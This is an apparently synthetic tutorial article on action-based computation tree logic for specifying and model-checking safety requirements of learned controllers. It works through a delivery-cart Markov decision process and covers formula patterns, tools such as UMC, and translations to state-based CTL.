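# Action-based computation tree logic for stating and checking the safety of learned controllers

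## Learned controllers, transition systems and temporal logic

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. Its formulas are precise enough for a program to check whether a model of the system satisfies them. Ordinary CTL formulas refer to the states a system can be in. *Action versus state based logics for transition systems* (de Nicola and Vaandrager, 1990) proposed an action-based version, whose formulas refer to the actions the system performs. Researchers developed CTL through work on concurrent programs and network protocols, and now also apply it to learned controllers, which are programs that choose actions by a rule obtained through training. The rule is usually encoded in a neural network, which people can't read as they would ordinary code.

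Whoever trains a controller supplies a reward, a number that the controller receives after each step and learns to make large over time. Safety requirements rarely come in that form. Some forbid an event, such as a delivery cart touching a person. Others restrict the order of events. For example, after seeing a person, the cart must not drive until it has braked. Still others limit the probability of an event, as when a blood bank wants the chance of running out of stock to stay below 5%.

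The blood bank example comes from *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), where a controller learns how many platelets to order for patients when each unit keeps for only about five days. The reward penalizes shortages five times as heavily as waste. This ratio determines how much waste is worth accepting to avoid one shortage, but it sets no upper limit on how often shortages occur. Gross had to compute that risk separately after training, and found a comfortably low 2.9% chance of a stockout within 200 steps.

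### Reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes

The training method here is reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto describe in the *Introduction* to their textbook as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trying. An action can also change the next situation and through it every later reward, so the benefit of a good action may come long after the learner takes it. The usual objective is the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

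A learner that explores by trial and error will sometimes try unsafe actions, as Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Training does not reliably remove this problem. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue that test runs cannot rule out failures that need rare conditions. They add that a controller, unlike an image classifier, helps to determine which inputs it receives next, because its actions change its situation. Small errors can therefore accumulate over a long run even when each decision seems sound by itself. To check any requirement about what happens over time, one has to examine the controller together with its surroundings.

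The standard model of a controller and its environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a starting state, a finite set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The controller picks the action, and the next state is then drawn at random according to P. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if an earlier event still matters, the modeller has to record it in the state.

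A policy is the rule by which a controller picks its action. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if the choice involves no randomness. A memoryless deterministic policy is a function π from states to actions. Once π fixes the action in every state, the result is a purely random system called the induced chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′).

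### The delivery cart

In a small example of these definitions, a cart has to deliver a parcel along a route where it may meet a person. The cart starts in the state "clear".

| State | Action or event | Who or what decides | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | drive | controller (only option) | moving |
| moving | arrive | chance, 0.9 | delivered |
| moving | see | chance, 0.1 | person ahead |
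| person ahead | brake | controller | waiting |
| person ahead | drive | controller | passing |
| waiting | pass | no choice | clear |
| passing | arrive | chance, 0.8 | delivered |
| passing | hit | chance, 0.2 | contact |
| delivered | idle | no choice | delivered |
| contact | idle | no choice | contact |

Drive and brake are actions of the controller. Arrive, see, pass and hit are events in its surroundings, and idle just keeps a finished run going. An MDP names only actions, and all the random outcomes of one action share its name. In PRISM, the modelling language in which Gross writes the platelet problem, each command likewise has one action name, followed by the possible outcomes and their probabilities. To put the cart into this form, one gives "moving" and "passing" each a single forced action with two outcomes. This translation loses nothing, since the two outcomes always lead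 to different states. The cart model names the events separately because a requirement may need to mention them.

The cart has two decision states, "clear" and "person ahead". It can only drive in "clear", but it can drive or brake in "person ahead", so two policies are possible. "Always drive" drives in both states, while "Brake for people" brakes when a person is ahead.

Which of these policies a learner ends up with depends on the rewards and the discount factor γ, which few people would recognise as a safety requirement. Suppose the cart earns 1 point for reaching "delivered" and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. From "person ahead", driving on delivers the parcel at the second step with probability 0.8, so its expected return is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Braking takes the cart through "waiting" and "clear", and the parcel arrives at the fourth step at the earliest. The expected return R of "brake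 for people" satisfies R = 0.9³ × 0.9 + 0.9⁴ × 0.1 × R, which gives about 0.70. A learner that maximises this reward perfectly will therefore drive on, and one time in five it will hit the person.

A large enough penalty for contact fixes this. It has to exceed about a tenth of a point with γ = 0.9, and has to be almost a full point with γ = 0.8, which discounts delayed rewards more heavily. The designer can simply choose a huge penalty in a model of seven states, but cannot easily see where the thresholds lie in one with millions of states and several competing penalties. Gross also notes that penalties are often not enough for complex safety requirements.

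### Names on transitions and facts in states

A logic can refer to the cart's actions or to its states. Smith (2013), in *State/event based versus purely Action or State based Logics*, compares the corresponding structures.

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set Act of action names and a transition relation. The relation is usually a set of triples (s, a, s′), each meaning that the system can perform a in state s and end up in s′. Smith labels each transition with a set of actions, which is empty for a step that an observer cannot see, but one name per transition is enough for the cart. Without their probabilities, the ten rows of the table are the triples of such a system, including (clear, drive, moving) and (moving, arrive, delivered).

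A Kripke structure labels states instead of transitions. Each transition is a bare pair (s, s′), and a labelling function assigns to each state the atomic propositions, or basic facts, that are true in it. For the cart, the fact "person" might hold only in the state "person ahead", and the fact "contact" only in the state "contact". The transition from "person ahead" to "passing" has no action name, so a formula cannot refer to it as "drive".

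Smith also defines the Kripke transition system, which labels transitions with names and states with facts. All these structures record only which steps are possible, so they do not distinguish a hit with probability 0.2 from one with probability one in a billion.

### The tree of futures

In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave CTL the form described here. They interpret formulas over a finite Kripke structure in which every state has at least one successor, and a path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. The cart idles forever in its last two states because a run that ended in a delivery would otherwise not count as a path.

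Unfolding the structure from any state gives a tree. The cart's tree starts at "clear" and has a single branch to "moving", which forks into "delivered" and "person ahead". "Person ahead" forks into "waiting" and "passing". "Waiting" leads back to "clear", where the whole tree repeats, so seven states produce an infinite tree. Choosing a policy removes one side of every fork at "person ahead" but leaves the forks decided by chance.

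CTL formulas combine path quantifiers with temporal operators. The path quantifiers are A, "on all paths from here", and E, "on at least one path from here". The temporal operators describe a single path. X means "in the next state", F "at some point", G "at every point", and U "until". In CTL, each temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier. Below are some formulas for the cart with their meanings in words, where ¬ means "not". The formulas are not necessarily true.

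| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| AX person | whichever step comes next, a person is then ahead |
| EX person | some next step leads to a person ahead |
| AG ¬contact | no run ever reaches contact |
| AF delivered | every run reaches a delivery |
| EF delivered | at least one run reaches a delivery |
| EG ¬delivered | at least one run never reaches a delivery |
| A[¬contact U delivered] | every run reaches a delivery, with no contact before it |

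The until operator is the most important. The formula A[f U g] holds in state s₀ if on every path s₀, s₁, s₂, … there is a position i ≥ 0 such that g holds at sᵢ and f holds at every earlier position. Since g must eventually hold, a path on which f holds forever but g never holds violates the formula. If g holds at s₀, f need not hold anywhere.

The remaining units are abbreviations. AF f stands for A[true U f], and EF f stands for E[true U f]. AG f stands for ¬EF ¬f, because f holds everywhere in the tree exactly when no path leads to a state where f is false. Similarly, EG f stands for ¬AF ¬f.

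Units can also be nested, which shows what the tree adds to a list of runs. AG EF delivered means that from every state the cart can reach, some continuation still leads to a delivery. One cannot judge that from a single run, because it depends on continuations the run did not take. Clarke and colleagues give a more familiar kind of example, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Let T₁ mean that the first process is trying to get the resource and C₁ that it has it. Then AG(T₁ → AF C₁) means that whenever the first process tries, it eventually succeeds, whatever the other one does. Their small model satisfied this formula.

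CTL cannot express how likely a path is, so a property required "on all paths" must hold on even the most improbable one. To state how rarely something happens, one needs a related logic such as probabilistic CTL (PCTL), whose formulas bound the probability that a run has some property.

### Safety and liveness

People who write such requirements distinguish safety properties, which assert that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which assert that something good eventually happens. Manolios and Trefler attribute this distinction to Leslie Lamport in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made it precise in *Defining Liveness*, treating a property as the set P of infinite sequences of states that comply with it.

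A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying P. So a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards. "No contact" is a safety property, and so are requirements about order. In Alpern and Schneider's example, first come, first served, the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. For the cart, the bad thing is a drive step after it sees a person and before it brakes, which braking later does not undo.

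P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in P. "The parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property. The definition covers all sequences of states, including those the cart cannot produce, so the property qualifies even though the cart idles forever after a contact and can then no longer deliver the parcel.

"Safety" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. "The ventilator eventually restarts" is a liveness property, even if a life depends on it. With a deadline of, say, 30 steps, it becomes a safety property, because an observer can tell at step 30 if the machine has failed. Safety properties alone are not enough to describe a useful machine, because a system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as Hillel Wayne remarks in the newsletter Computer Things.

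Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give "until" as an example. The cart's A[¬contact U delivered] splits into the safety property "no contact before a delivery" and the liveness property "a delivery eventually comes". A bound on probability is neither kind, because it does not classify individual runs as good or bad. For example, one stockout does not show that the stockout rate exceeds 5%.

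### What a model checker takes in and returns

Model checking determines whether a temporal logic formula holds in a model by examining all the model's reachable states. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, traces the method to work done in 1981 by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Sifakis in France. If the formula doesn't hold, a model checker can return a counterexample, a run that shows the failure. Checkers for probabilistic models can also return a number, which is how Gross obtained the 2.9%.

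The form of a counterexample depends on the requirement. A finite run is enough to show that a safety property fails, as Tripakis (2019) notes in *Formal Specification*, but showing that a liveness property fails takes an infinite run. In a finite model, the checker can present the infinite run as a path into a loop that the system could repeat forever without the required event happening. A single run cannot show that a formula such as EF delivered fails, because the formula fails only when no possible run leads to delivery.

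Engineers often find the counterexample more useful than the verdict, because it shows them where to look for the problem. The verdict applies only to the model, whichever algorithm produces it. The cart's model leaves out the case where someone steps out from a doorway while the cart is passing someone else, and its 0.2 chance of a hit is a value the modeller entered in the table.

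## Writing a requirement about actions

The cart must not drive between seeing a person and braking. This requirement uses three of the action names on the cart's transitions and no facts about its states. To express it in ordinary CTL, a modeller first has to find or add state facts that show which action the cart has just taken. Action-based CTL, which de Nicola and Vaandrager proposed in 1990, lets a formula use the action names directly.

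A formula of this logic is true or false in a state of a labelled transition system. The path quantifiers A and E mean the same as in CTL, but each temporal operator can include a description of the actions that a run may take.

### Action formulas and the next step

An action formula picks out a set of actions. The simplest is a single name, and longer ones are built from names with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). The cart's model has seven names, so ¬brake picks out the other six. The formula drive ∨ brake picks out the controller's two actions, while drive ∧ brake picks out nothing, because each transition carries only one name. As action formulas, "true" stands for all seven names and "false" for none.

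Some models also contain a silent action, written τ, which is an internal step that an observer cannot see. It isn't one of the action names, so it satisfies no action formula, not even "true". The formula ¬brake therefore means "any visible action except brake", though it is easy to misread as "anything except brake".

Gnesi and ter Beek (2019), in *Axiomatising and Contextualising ACTL*, give the full grammar. Here φ and ψ are formulas about states, γ is a formula about a single run, α and β are action formulas, and vertical bars separate the alternatives:

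φ, ψ ::= true | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | Eγ | Aγ

γ ::= Xφ | X{α} φ | X{τ} φ | φ {α} U ψ | φ {α} U {β} ψ

Gnesi and ter Beek write the action formulas as subscripts. The braces follow the input language of the model checker UMC, which Mazzanti documents in *UMC Logics (V3.2)*. The grammar has no atomic facts such as "person" or "contact", so a formula can describe a state only by what the system can do from that state.

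EX{α} φ holds in a state if at least one step with an action in α leads to a state where φ holds. X{τ} does the same for silent steps, and a plain X accepts any step. AX{α} φ requires every next step to have an action in α and lead to a state where φ holds. In the state "moving", AX{see} φ is false whatever φ is, because the cart may arrive instead of seeing someone. AX{see} φ therefore does not express "after every sighting, φ".

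### The two until operators

E[φ {α} U ψ] is CTL's until operator restricted to certain steps. It holds if some run reaches a state where ψ is true, passes only through states where φ is true on the way, and uses only steps that are silent or in α. The run may have no steps, so the formula holds if ψ is already true.

E[φ {α} U {β} ψ] adds a condition on the last step, which makes it the operator to use when the requirement is about an action happening. It holds in a state s₀ if there is a run that starts in s₀, goes on through s₁, s₂ and so on, and has a position k ≥ 0 such that:

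- φ is true in every state from s₀ to sₖ;
- every step before sₖ is silent or has an action in α;
- the step from sₖ to sₖ₊₁ has an action in β;
- ψ is true in sₖ₊₁.

The run needs at least one step here, because the β-step must occur even if ψ is already true. The β-step must be visible, since τ satisfies no action formula. It doesn't have to satisfy α, and φ may be false in the state where it ends. If k is 0, the β-step comes first and no step has to satisfy α.

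For the cart, the formula E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true] holds in a state if some run from that state drives without braking first. Both of its conditions on states are "true", so only the actions matter. The formula holds in "person ahead", where the cart can drive immediately, and in "waiting", where the cart can take the step "pass", which is not a brake, and then drive. It is false in "delivered", where the cart only idles. It also becomes false in "person ahead" once the policy "brake for people" removes the option of driving, because the only step left is a brake.

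With A in place of E, every run from the state must meet the conditions. For instance, A[true {true} U {arrive} true] means that every run contains an arrival. The operators F and G are abbreviations, as in CTL. EF φ stands for E[true {true} U φ], AF φ for A[true {true} U φ], and AG φ for ¬EF ¬φ. All three allow any step, visible or silent.

### After every step of a given kind

"After every sighting, φ" needs an operator that the grammar lacks, but the until can supply it. De Nicola, Fantechi and colleagues, in *An action based framework for verifying logical and behavioural properties*, start from its counterpart, "some α-step leads to φ":

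⟨α⟩ φ = E[true {false} U {α} φ]

The action formula "false" permits no visible action, so only silent steps can come before the α-step. "After every α-step, φ" is then the absence of an α-step that leads to a state where φ fails:

[α] φ = ¬⟨α⟩ ¬φ = ¬E[true {false} U {α} ¬φ]

If no α-step is possible, [α] φ is true whatever φ is. No state satisfies "false", so [hit] false holds only in states where the system cannot perform a hit, which makes it a short way to exclude that action.

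The operator [α] skips silent steps before the α-step but not after it. As Gnesi and ter Beek point out, [α] φ therefore requires φ to hold in the state where the α-step ends. The formula [α][τ] φ also covers the silent steps that follow, because [τ] φ means that φ holds in the current state and in every state reachable from it by silent steps alone.

This notation varies between papers and tools. *Witness and Counterexample Automata for ACTL* (Meolic, Fantechi and Gnesi, 2004) uses the same square brackets for an operator that applies only to the immediate next step. So does UMC, which uses double brackets for the version that skips silent steps. Most safety requirements put the operator directly after AG, where both readings mean the same because AG already covers every state reached through silent steps.

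The modeller decides which steps are silent. In *Logiques temporelles basées sur actions pour la vérification des systèmes asynchrones*, Mateescu (2003) models Peterson's protocol, which lets two processes take turns with a shared resource. He hides all reads and writes of the protocol's three shared variables because none of the requirements mentions them. Merging the states that an observer cannot tell apart then leaves 25 states and 46 transitions, few enough to inspect by eye. In UMC, users choose which steps are visible and can, for example, include only signals sent to the outside.

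Silent steps can still make a reasonable-looking formula fail when it shouldn't. Suppose the cart's model had a silent step after each sighting, while the software processes the camera image. Then [see] AX{brake} true, "after a sighting, the next step is a brake", would fail even for a cart that always brakes, because the next step is the silent one. The intended requirement is probably that the next visible action is a brake, which can be written as [see] A[true {false} U {brake} true]. This formula would fail only if the software could get stuck processing the image forever, or if another visible action could come first.

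A state with no outgoing step also needs a convention, and Meolic and colleagues give it a silent loop so that every run is infinite. The cart's "idle" loops serve the same purpose, but "idle" is a visible action.

### The cart's requirement

The requirement "after seeing a person, never drive before braking" is easiest to translate from the inside out, beginning with what must not happen. From the moment of the sighting, a bad run takes some steps without braking and then drives:

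E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true]

A negation in front rules out every such run:

¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true]

This should hold after each sighting, so [see] comes next. On its own, however, [see] concerns only sightings that are the first visible action from the current state. In the starting state "clear", the first visible action is always a drive, and the formula would be true for no good reason. AG extends it to every state that the cart can reach:

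AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true]

The cart's model has a single see-transition, which ends in "person ahead". The formula fails when both of the controller's options are open, because the run "drive, see, drive" breaks the requirement at its third step, whether or not anyone gets hurt afterwards. The formula also fails for the policy "always drive", but it holds for "brake for people".

Meolic and colleagues identify a class of formulas whose failure can always be explained by a single finite run. This formula belongs to that class, so an engineer who checks it will never have to interpret a tree of possible runs.

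The same requirement has an equivalent form that some readers find easier. In *Model Checking of Action-Based Concurrent Systems*, Mateescu (2008) attaches an action formula to AG as well, so that AG{α} φ means that φ holds in every state reachable through α-steps and silent steps. He uses it to require that two processes never use a resource at the same time. After process 0 enters, process 1 cannot enter before process 0 releases the resource. With the cart's actions in place of his, the formula is AG [see] AG{¬brake} [drive] false.

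Neither form requires the cart to brake, so a cart that sees a person and then stands still forever satisfies both. The formula AG [see] A[true {¬drive} U {brake} true] means "after a sighting, no drive until a brake". As in CTL, an until also requires its last step to occur, so this formula combines the safety requirement with the liveness requirement that a brake eventually comes.

De Nicola and colleagues combine safety and liveness in their example of a railway crossing. In every state where a car can cross, they require A[true {¬tcross} U {ccross} true], where tcross and ccross are the crossings of a train and of a car. They present the formula as mutual exclusion, a safety property, but it also requires that the car eventually crosses. This extra requirement may be welcome, but if the check fails, the reader has to work out whether a train can cross before the car does or the car may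 never cross.

An "unless" operator, also known as weak until, separates the two by allowing the run to go on forever without the last step. *ACTLW* (Meolic, Kapus and Brezočnik, 2008) builds a later version of action-based CTL, also called ACTLW, from until and unless alone. In the original logic, negating an E-until gives the effect of unless, as in the cart's formula.

### Five patterns

Many requirements on controllers are variants of a few patterns. The table gives five of these patterns with the cart's action names, which the reader can replace.

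| Pattern | Example | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden action | the cart never hits anyone | AG [hit] false | safety |
| forbidden order | after a sighting, no drive before a brake | AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true] | safety |
| required response | a brake eventually follows every sighting | AG [see] A[true {true} U {brake} true] | liveness |
| action allowed only after permission | no arrival before the first drive | ¬E[true {¬drive} U {arrive} true] | safety |
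| no action after shutdown | after a hit, the cart only idles | AG [hit] AG [¬idle] false | safety |

In the permission pattern, "drive" is the permission. The formula has no AG in front because it concerns runs from the start. With AG it would fail in "moving", from which the cart can arrive without driving again. As written, the formula requires permission only once. If a robot needs a new permit for every use of its arm, the author has to add a second formula, AG [use] ¬E[true {¬permit} U {use} true], which requires a new permit between one use and the next.

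The shutdown pattern normally ends in AG [true] false, which means that no visible action ever happens again. The cart fails this condition after a hit, even though it stands still, because its "idle" loop counts as a visible action. One can either exempt "idle" in the formula, as in the table, or make it silent in the model.

A requirement that a response eventually follows is false if even one run postpones the response forever, as can happen at the railway crossing. De Nicola and colleagues require that every approaching train eventually crosses, with no other train approaching in the meantime, which they write as AG [train] A[true {¬train} U {tcross} true]. They require the same for cars. In their specification, a semaphore admits either the train or a car, and nothing prevents it from admitting a car each time. A train can then wait forever, so the formula is false in that model.

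The cart has the same problem under the policy "brake for people". It could meet a person on every attempt and repeat drive, see, brake, pass without end. The requirement that every run contains an arrival therefore fails, although each further repetition has a chance of only one in ten. Mateescu's slides offer a weaker requirement for such cases:

AG{¬arrive} EF ⟨arrive⟩ true

The requirement means that as long as the cart has not arrived, it can still arrive. "Brake for people" satisfies this, and if the induced chain is finite, the cart therefore arrives with probability 1. "Always drive" does not satisfy it, because the cart cannot arrive after a hit.

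### A plausible mistranslation

Someone who wants a brake to follow every sighting might well write

AG [see] AF ⟨brake⟩ true

and read it as "after every sighting, eventually a brake". But ⟨brake⟩ true means only that a brake is possible. In "person ahead" it is possible, so the formula is true of the cart's full model. The run drive, see, drive, hit, idle, idle, … exposes the error, since it contains a sighting and no brake. The formula in the table, with its until, is false because of this run.

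Mateescu warns against confusing reaching a state where an action can happen with performing the action. Slides by ISTI CNR (2003), the research institute in Pisa where much of the work on this logic took place, give AF EX{good} true as the form of "something good eventually happens". But that formula also holds if the good action is available at some point on every run, even if the system never takes it.

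Holding the policy fixed does not always remove the error. The chain induced by "always drive" has no brake-transition, so the mistaken formula correctly fails there. But chance events can cause the same error. AG [drive] AF ⟨arrive⟩ true holds for "always drive" because an arrival is possible after each drive, yet the run above is also a run of this policy, and the cart never arrives on it.

### Where the logic came from

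Action-based CTL was a by-product of De Nicola and Vaandrager's search, in *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation*, for logics that match branching bisimulation, a notion of when two systems behave alike. Under this notion, each system can match the other's visible actions while passing through states that offer equivalent options, and silent steps in between don't count. To connect branching bisimulation with state-based logics, they built structures with labels on both states and transitions, which led them to the action-based version of CTL.

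De Nicola and colleagues had in mind process algebras, notations for composing a concurrent system out of small components. The meaning of such a description is a labelled transition system. At the time, people usually checked a description by proving it equivalent to a second, more abstract one. De Nicola and colleagues object that even very abstract descriptions tend to be too concrete, because they still specify how the whole system behaves. With a logic, one can state a single property and leave the rest open. The same argument applies to learned controllers, for which nobody has a second description.

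De Nicola and colleagues found existing logics for transition systems either too weak or too computationally demanding. The weak one, Hennessy-Milner logic, has only the operators ⟨a⟩ and [a] besides "true" and the connectives. These can distinguish two drinks machines in Mateescu's slides. One takes the money and then lets the customer choose between coffee and tea, while in the other, the drink is already determined when the machine takes the money. Both produce the same sequences of actions, but only the first satisfies [money](⟨coffee⟩ true ∧ ⟨tea⟩ true). However, each operator looks only one visible step ahead, so a formula of fixed length covers a fixed number of visible steps. Hennessy-Milner logic therefore cannot express the cart's requirement, which has to cover sightings after any number of steps.

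The modal mu-calculus adds recursive definitions to Hennessy-Milner logic, as least and greatest fixed points. These can define both until operators and can also describe runs that action-based CTL cannot. Mateescu's example is a run that alternates a and b any number of times before it reaches a state where c is possible. Mazzanti's is a run on which some action occurs infinitely often. De Nicola and colleagues objected that checking mu-calculus formulas took exponential time. Mazzanti, whose tool accepts the whole mu-calculus, adds that people find the formulas hard to write and understand.

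De Nicola and colleagues check action-based CTL formulas in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. They translate the model and the formula into their state-based equivalents, then run an existing CTL checker. The logic can express most safety requirements on a controller, and the patterns above rarely require a stronger one.

### Tools

Gnesi and ter Beek trace the tools back to AMC, a model checker for action-based CTL presented in 1991. Its developers later integrated AMC and SAM, which works on compact symbolic representations of sets of states, into a verification environment called JACK. The same institute then developed the KandISTI family, whose members FMC, UMC, CMC and VMC accept different kinds of system description and logics based on action-based CTL. These tools work "on the fly", generating states only as the check needs them.

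In UMC, the cart's requirement is written AG [see] not E[true {not brake} U {drive} true], almost as above. Mazzanti warns that {true} after a next-step operator also covers silent steps in UMC, whereas in the original logic it covers only visible ones.

Two tools come from elsewhere. EST reads both action-based CTL and ACTLW, according to *Formalna specifikacija in verifikacija lastnosti uravnavanja laktoznega operona z orodjem EST*, a Slovenian paper that applies it to gene regulation in bacteria. EVALUATOR 3.0, part of the CADP toolbox, accepts a restricted mu-calculus with action formulas and regular expressions, as *Efficient On-the-Fly Model-Checking for Regular Alternation-Free Mu-Calculus* describes. Regular expressions suit requirements about order. In the notation of Mateescu's slides, the cart's requirement becomes

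[true* . see . (¬brake)* . drive] false

where a dot means "followed by" and a star means "any number of times". In this notation, "true" and ¬brake include silent steps.

*Generating and Employing Witness Automata for ACTLW Formulae* (Vogrin, Meolic and Kapus, 2022) starts from the fact that a model checker usually returns one run, which shows a single reason for its verdict. Earlier automata by Meolic and colleagues can represent all the finite runs that explain a failure, which helps engineers who want to turn each run into a test.

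All these tools take as input a transition system or a description from which they can generate one. None of them accepts a neural network, so someone first has to build a model in which the trained policy makes the choices.

### Two logics with one abbreviation

De Nicola and Vaandrager abbreviated their logic to "ACTL", but in papers on learned controllers, "ACTL" often means universal CTL, the part of ordinary CTL limited to claims about all possible futures. According to Meolic and colleagues, universal CTL was originally written ∀CTL, and authors later replaced ∀ with A because it was easier to write, although the abbreviation "ACTL" was already taken.

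Universal CTL has no action labels. Its formulas refer to facts about states, apply negation only to those facts, and use the quantifier A but not E. Researchers favour it for controllers with continuous states because its formulas carry over from a suitably simplified model to the real one. If the fact "waiting" is true only in the cart's state of that name, one can compare a formula of each kind:

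| Logic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| action-based CTL | AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true] | after a sighting, no drive before a brake |
| universal CTL | AG(person → AX waiting) | whenever a person is ahead, the cart is waiting in the next state |

Both formulas hold for "brake for people" and fail for "always drive". If the cart's designers add a state, say one in which the cart sounds a horn before it brakes, the action-based formula still holds, but the universal one fails and needs rewriting.

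The quickest way to tell which logic a paper means by "ACTL" is to look at its models. If the transitions are labeled with names and action formulas appear beside X and U, the logic is action-based CTL. If the states are labeled with facts and the transitions are unlabeled, it is almost certainly universal CTL. *Specifying and Testing Distributed Protocols with Action Temporal Logic* uses "ACTL" for a third, unrelated language that describes events in execution logs.

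## Choosing between action labels, state labels and probabilities

To check the cart's braking requirement with an ordinary CTL checker, a modeller has to move the action names from the transitions into the states. This matters for learned controllers because PCTL, the probabilistic logic researchers most often use with them, also refers only to states.

### Moving action names into states

De Nicola and colleagues insert a new state into every visible transition. The cart's step from "person ahead" to "waiting" becomes two steps, and the state between them carries the single fact "brake". The original states carry a new fact, ⊥, which marks that no visible action is under way. Silent steps stay as they are. A model without dead ends that has n states and m transitions, u of them silent, ends up with n + m − u states and 2m − u transitions. The cart model grows from 7 states and 10 transitions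 to 17 states and 20 transitions.

The formula has to change as well. E[φ {α} U {β} ψ] becomes

E[((⊥ ∧ φ′) ∨ (¬⊥ ∧ α)) U (¬⊥ ∧ β ∧ EX(⊥ ∧ ψ′))]

where φ′ and ψ′ are the translations of φ and ψ. On the way, original states have to satisfy φ′ and inserted states have to satisfy α. The run must then reach an inserted state with an action in β, followed by an original state where ψ′ holds.

This produces a formula several times as long as necessary for the cart's bad run, E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true]. Because "brake" is never true in an original state, and an original state always follows an inserted one, the formula can be shortened to E[¬brake U drive]. The whole requirement is then AG(see → ¬E[¬brake U drive]), which is as readable as the action-based version.

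Shortening by hand is error-prone, though. For the robot that needs a new permit for every use of its arm, the formula AG(use → ¬E[¬permit U use]) looks like the same pattern but fails at the first use, because the state labelled "use" already satisfies the until. Putting an EX in front of the E corrects this by starting the check at the next state.

Hermanns, Katoen and colleagues say in *Towards model checking stochastic process algebra* that the model and formula both grow by a factor of 2. That is right for the transitions, but the number of states can grow by more, as it does for the cart. The growth is still modest. The bigger problem comes when a check fails, because the CTL checker returns a counterexample for the translated model and formula. De Nicola and colleagues considered translating counterexamples back, but judged that this would take at least as much effort as writing a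 new checker. Hermanns and colleagues note that direct checkers for action-based CTL later became more popular than the translation.

The other method stores the last action in the state. Hermanns and colleagues sketch a version inspired by Emerson and Lei, in which each state splits into one copy for every action that can lead into it. "Delivered" needs one copy for a cart that has just arrived and another for a cart that has been idling. With an extra copy of "clear" for the start, the cart has 10 reachable states. In the worst case, this method multiplies the number of states by the largest number of different actions that lead into any one state.

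Storing the last action keeps each transition a single step, which helps when a requirement counts steps. Inserting a state into every transition instead doubles the count, so "within 200 steps" has to become "within 400 steps".

### Equal expressive power

Translations between action labels and state labels suggest that neither kind can express more than the other. De Nicola and Vaandrager proved this for two larger logics, CTL* and its action-based counterpart, which have "essentially the same power". CTL* is CTL without the rule that every temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier. They translated models and formulas in both directions so that a formula is true in a model exactly when its translation is true in the translated model.

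The result does not make the two logics interchangeable on a given model. If two differently named actions lead from the same state to the same next state, the corresponding Kripke structure has one transition for both, and no CTL formula can distinguish them. The modeller has to do the translation before a CTL formula can refer to which action was taken.

Smith gives mappings for CTL and action-based CTL. To turn facts into actions, he gives each state a twin. A step labelled with a special marker leads from the state to its twin, and the step back is labelled with the names of all the facts that hold in the original state. "The fact p holds here" then becomes "after a marker step, a step whose label includes p is possible".

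As printed, this mapping has a gap, because the detours to the twins create runs that the original model doesn't have, and Smith's path quantifiers range over those runs too. For instance, the formula AX p becomes false in every original state, because one of the next states is always the twin. Exempting runs that enter a twin, which a formula can distinguish by the missing marker step, fixes this. The mapping from actions to facts doesn't have the problem because it adds no such detours.

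### Logics with both kinds of label

Some requirements mention actions and facts together. "Never drive while a person is within two metres" is an example, since driving is an action and the distance is a measurement. Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2011), in *A state/event-based model-checking approach for the analysis of abstract system properties*, describe UCTL, a logic for models that have names on their transitions and facts in their states. Its grammar is that of action-based CTL with atomic facts and an "unless" operator added. For the cart, one can write

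AG(person → ¬EX{drive} true)

which means that the cart never drives when a person is ahead. Without the facts, UCTL reduces to action-based CTL, and without the action formulas it reduces to CTL.

UCTL adds no expressive power. Smith maps it into CTL by inserting states into the transitions as before, while the original states keep their facts. He also maps it into action-based CTL using the twins, which leaves the same gap to repair. The case for UCTL is convenience. Müller-Olm, Schmidt and Steffen pointed out that either kind of label can encode the other but that modellers often find it natural to have both, and Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues agree in *States and Events in KandISTI*. Their retrospective also lists several relatives of UCTL, such as ARCTL, which limits CTL's operators to runs whose actions satisfy an action formula, and SE-LTL, which has no path quantifiers.

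Action-based CTL has narrower tool support than CTL. In the KandISTI family, UMC makes the fullest use of both action and state labels, while FMC and VMC have no state labels.

### A shortcut for deterministic memoryless policies

For many learned controllers, action labels are easy to translate into state labels. A deterministic memoryless policy π fixes the action in every state, so all the controller's steps out of a state s have the same name, π(s). The modeller can therefore add π(s) to the facts that hold in s and drop the names from the transitions. The induced chain keeps its states, transitions and probabilities. If the fact "brake" holds in a state, the controller brakes there.

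The formulas also become simpler. A condition on the action taken from a state is now a condition on the state itself, so E[φ {α} U {β} ψ] becomes E[(φ ∧ α) U (φ ∧ β ∧ EX ψ)]. If ψ is "true", as in all the until-formulas among the five patterns, EX ψ can be omitted, and the same translation then works with A in place of E.

Under "brake for people", the cart's state "person ahead" carries the facts "person" and "brake", and "clear" carries "drive". The sighting is an event rather than a choice of the controller, but it always ends in "person ahead", so the fact "person" can stand in for it. The requirement becomes

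AG(person → ¬E[¬brake U drive])

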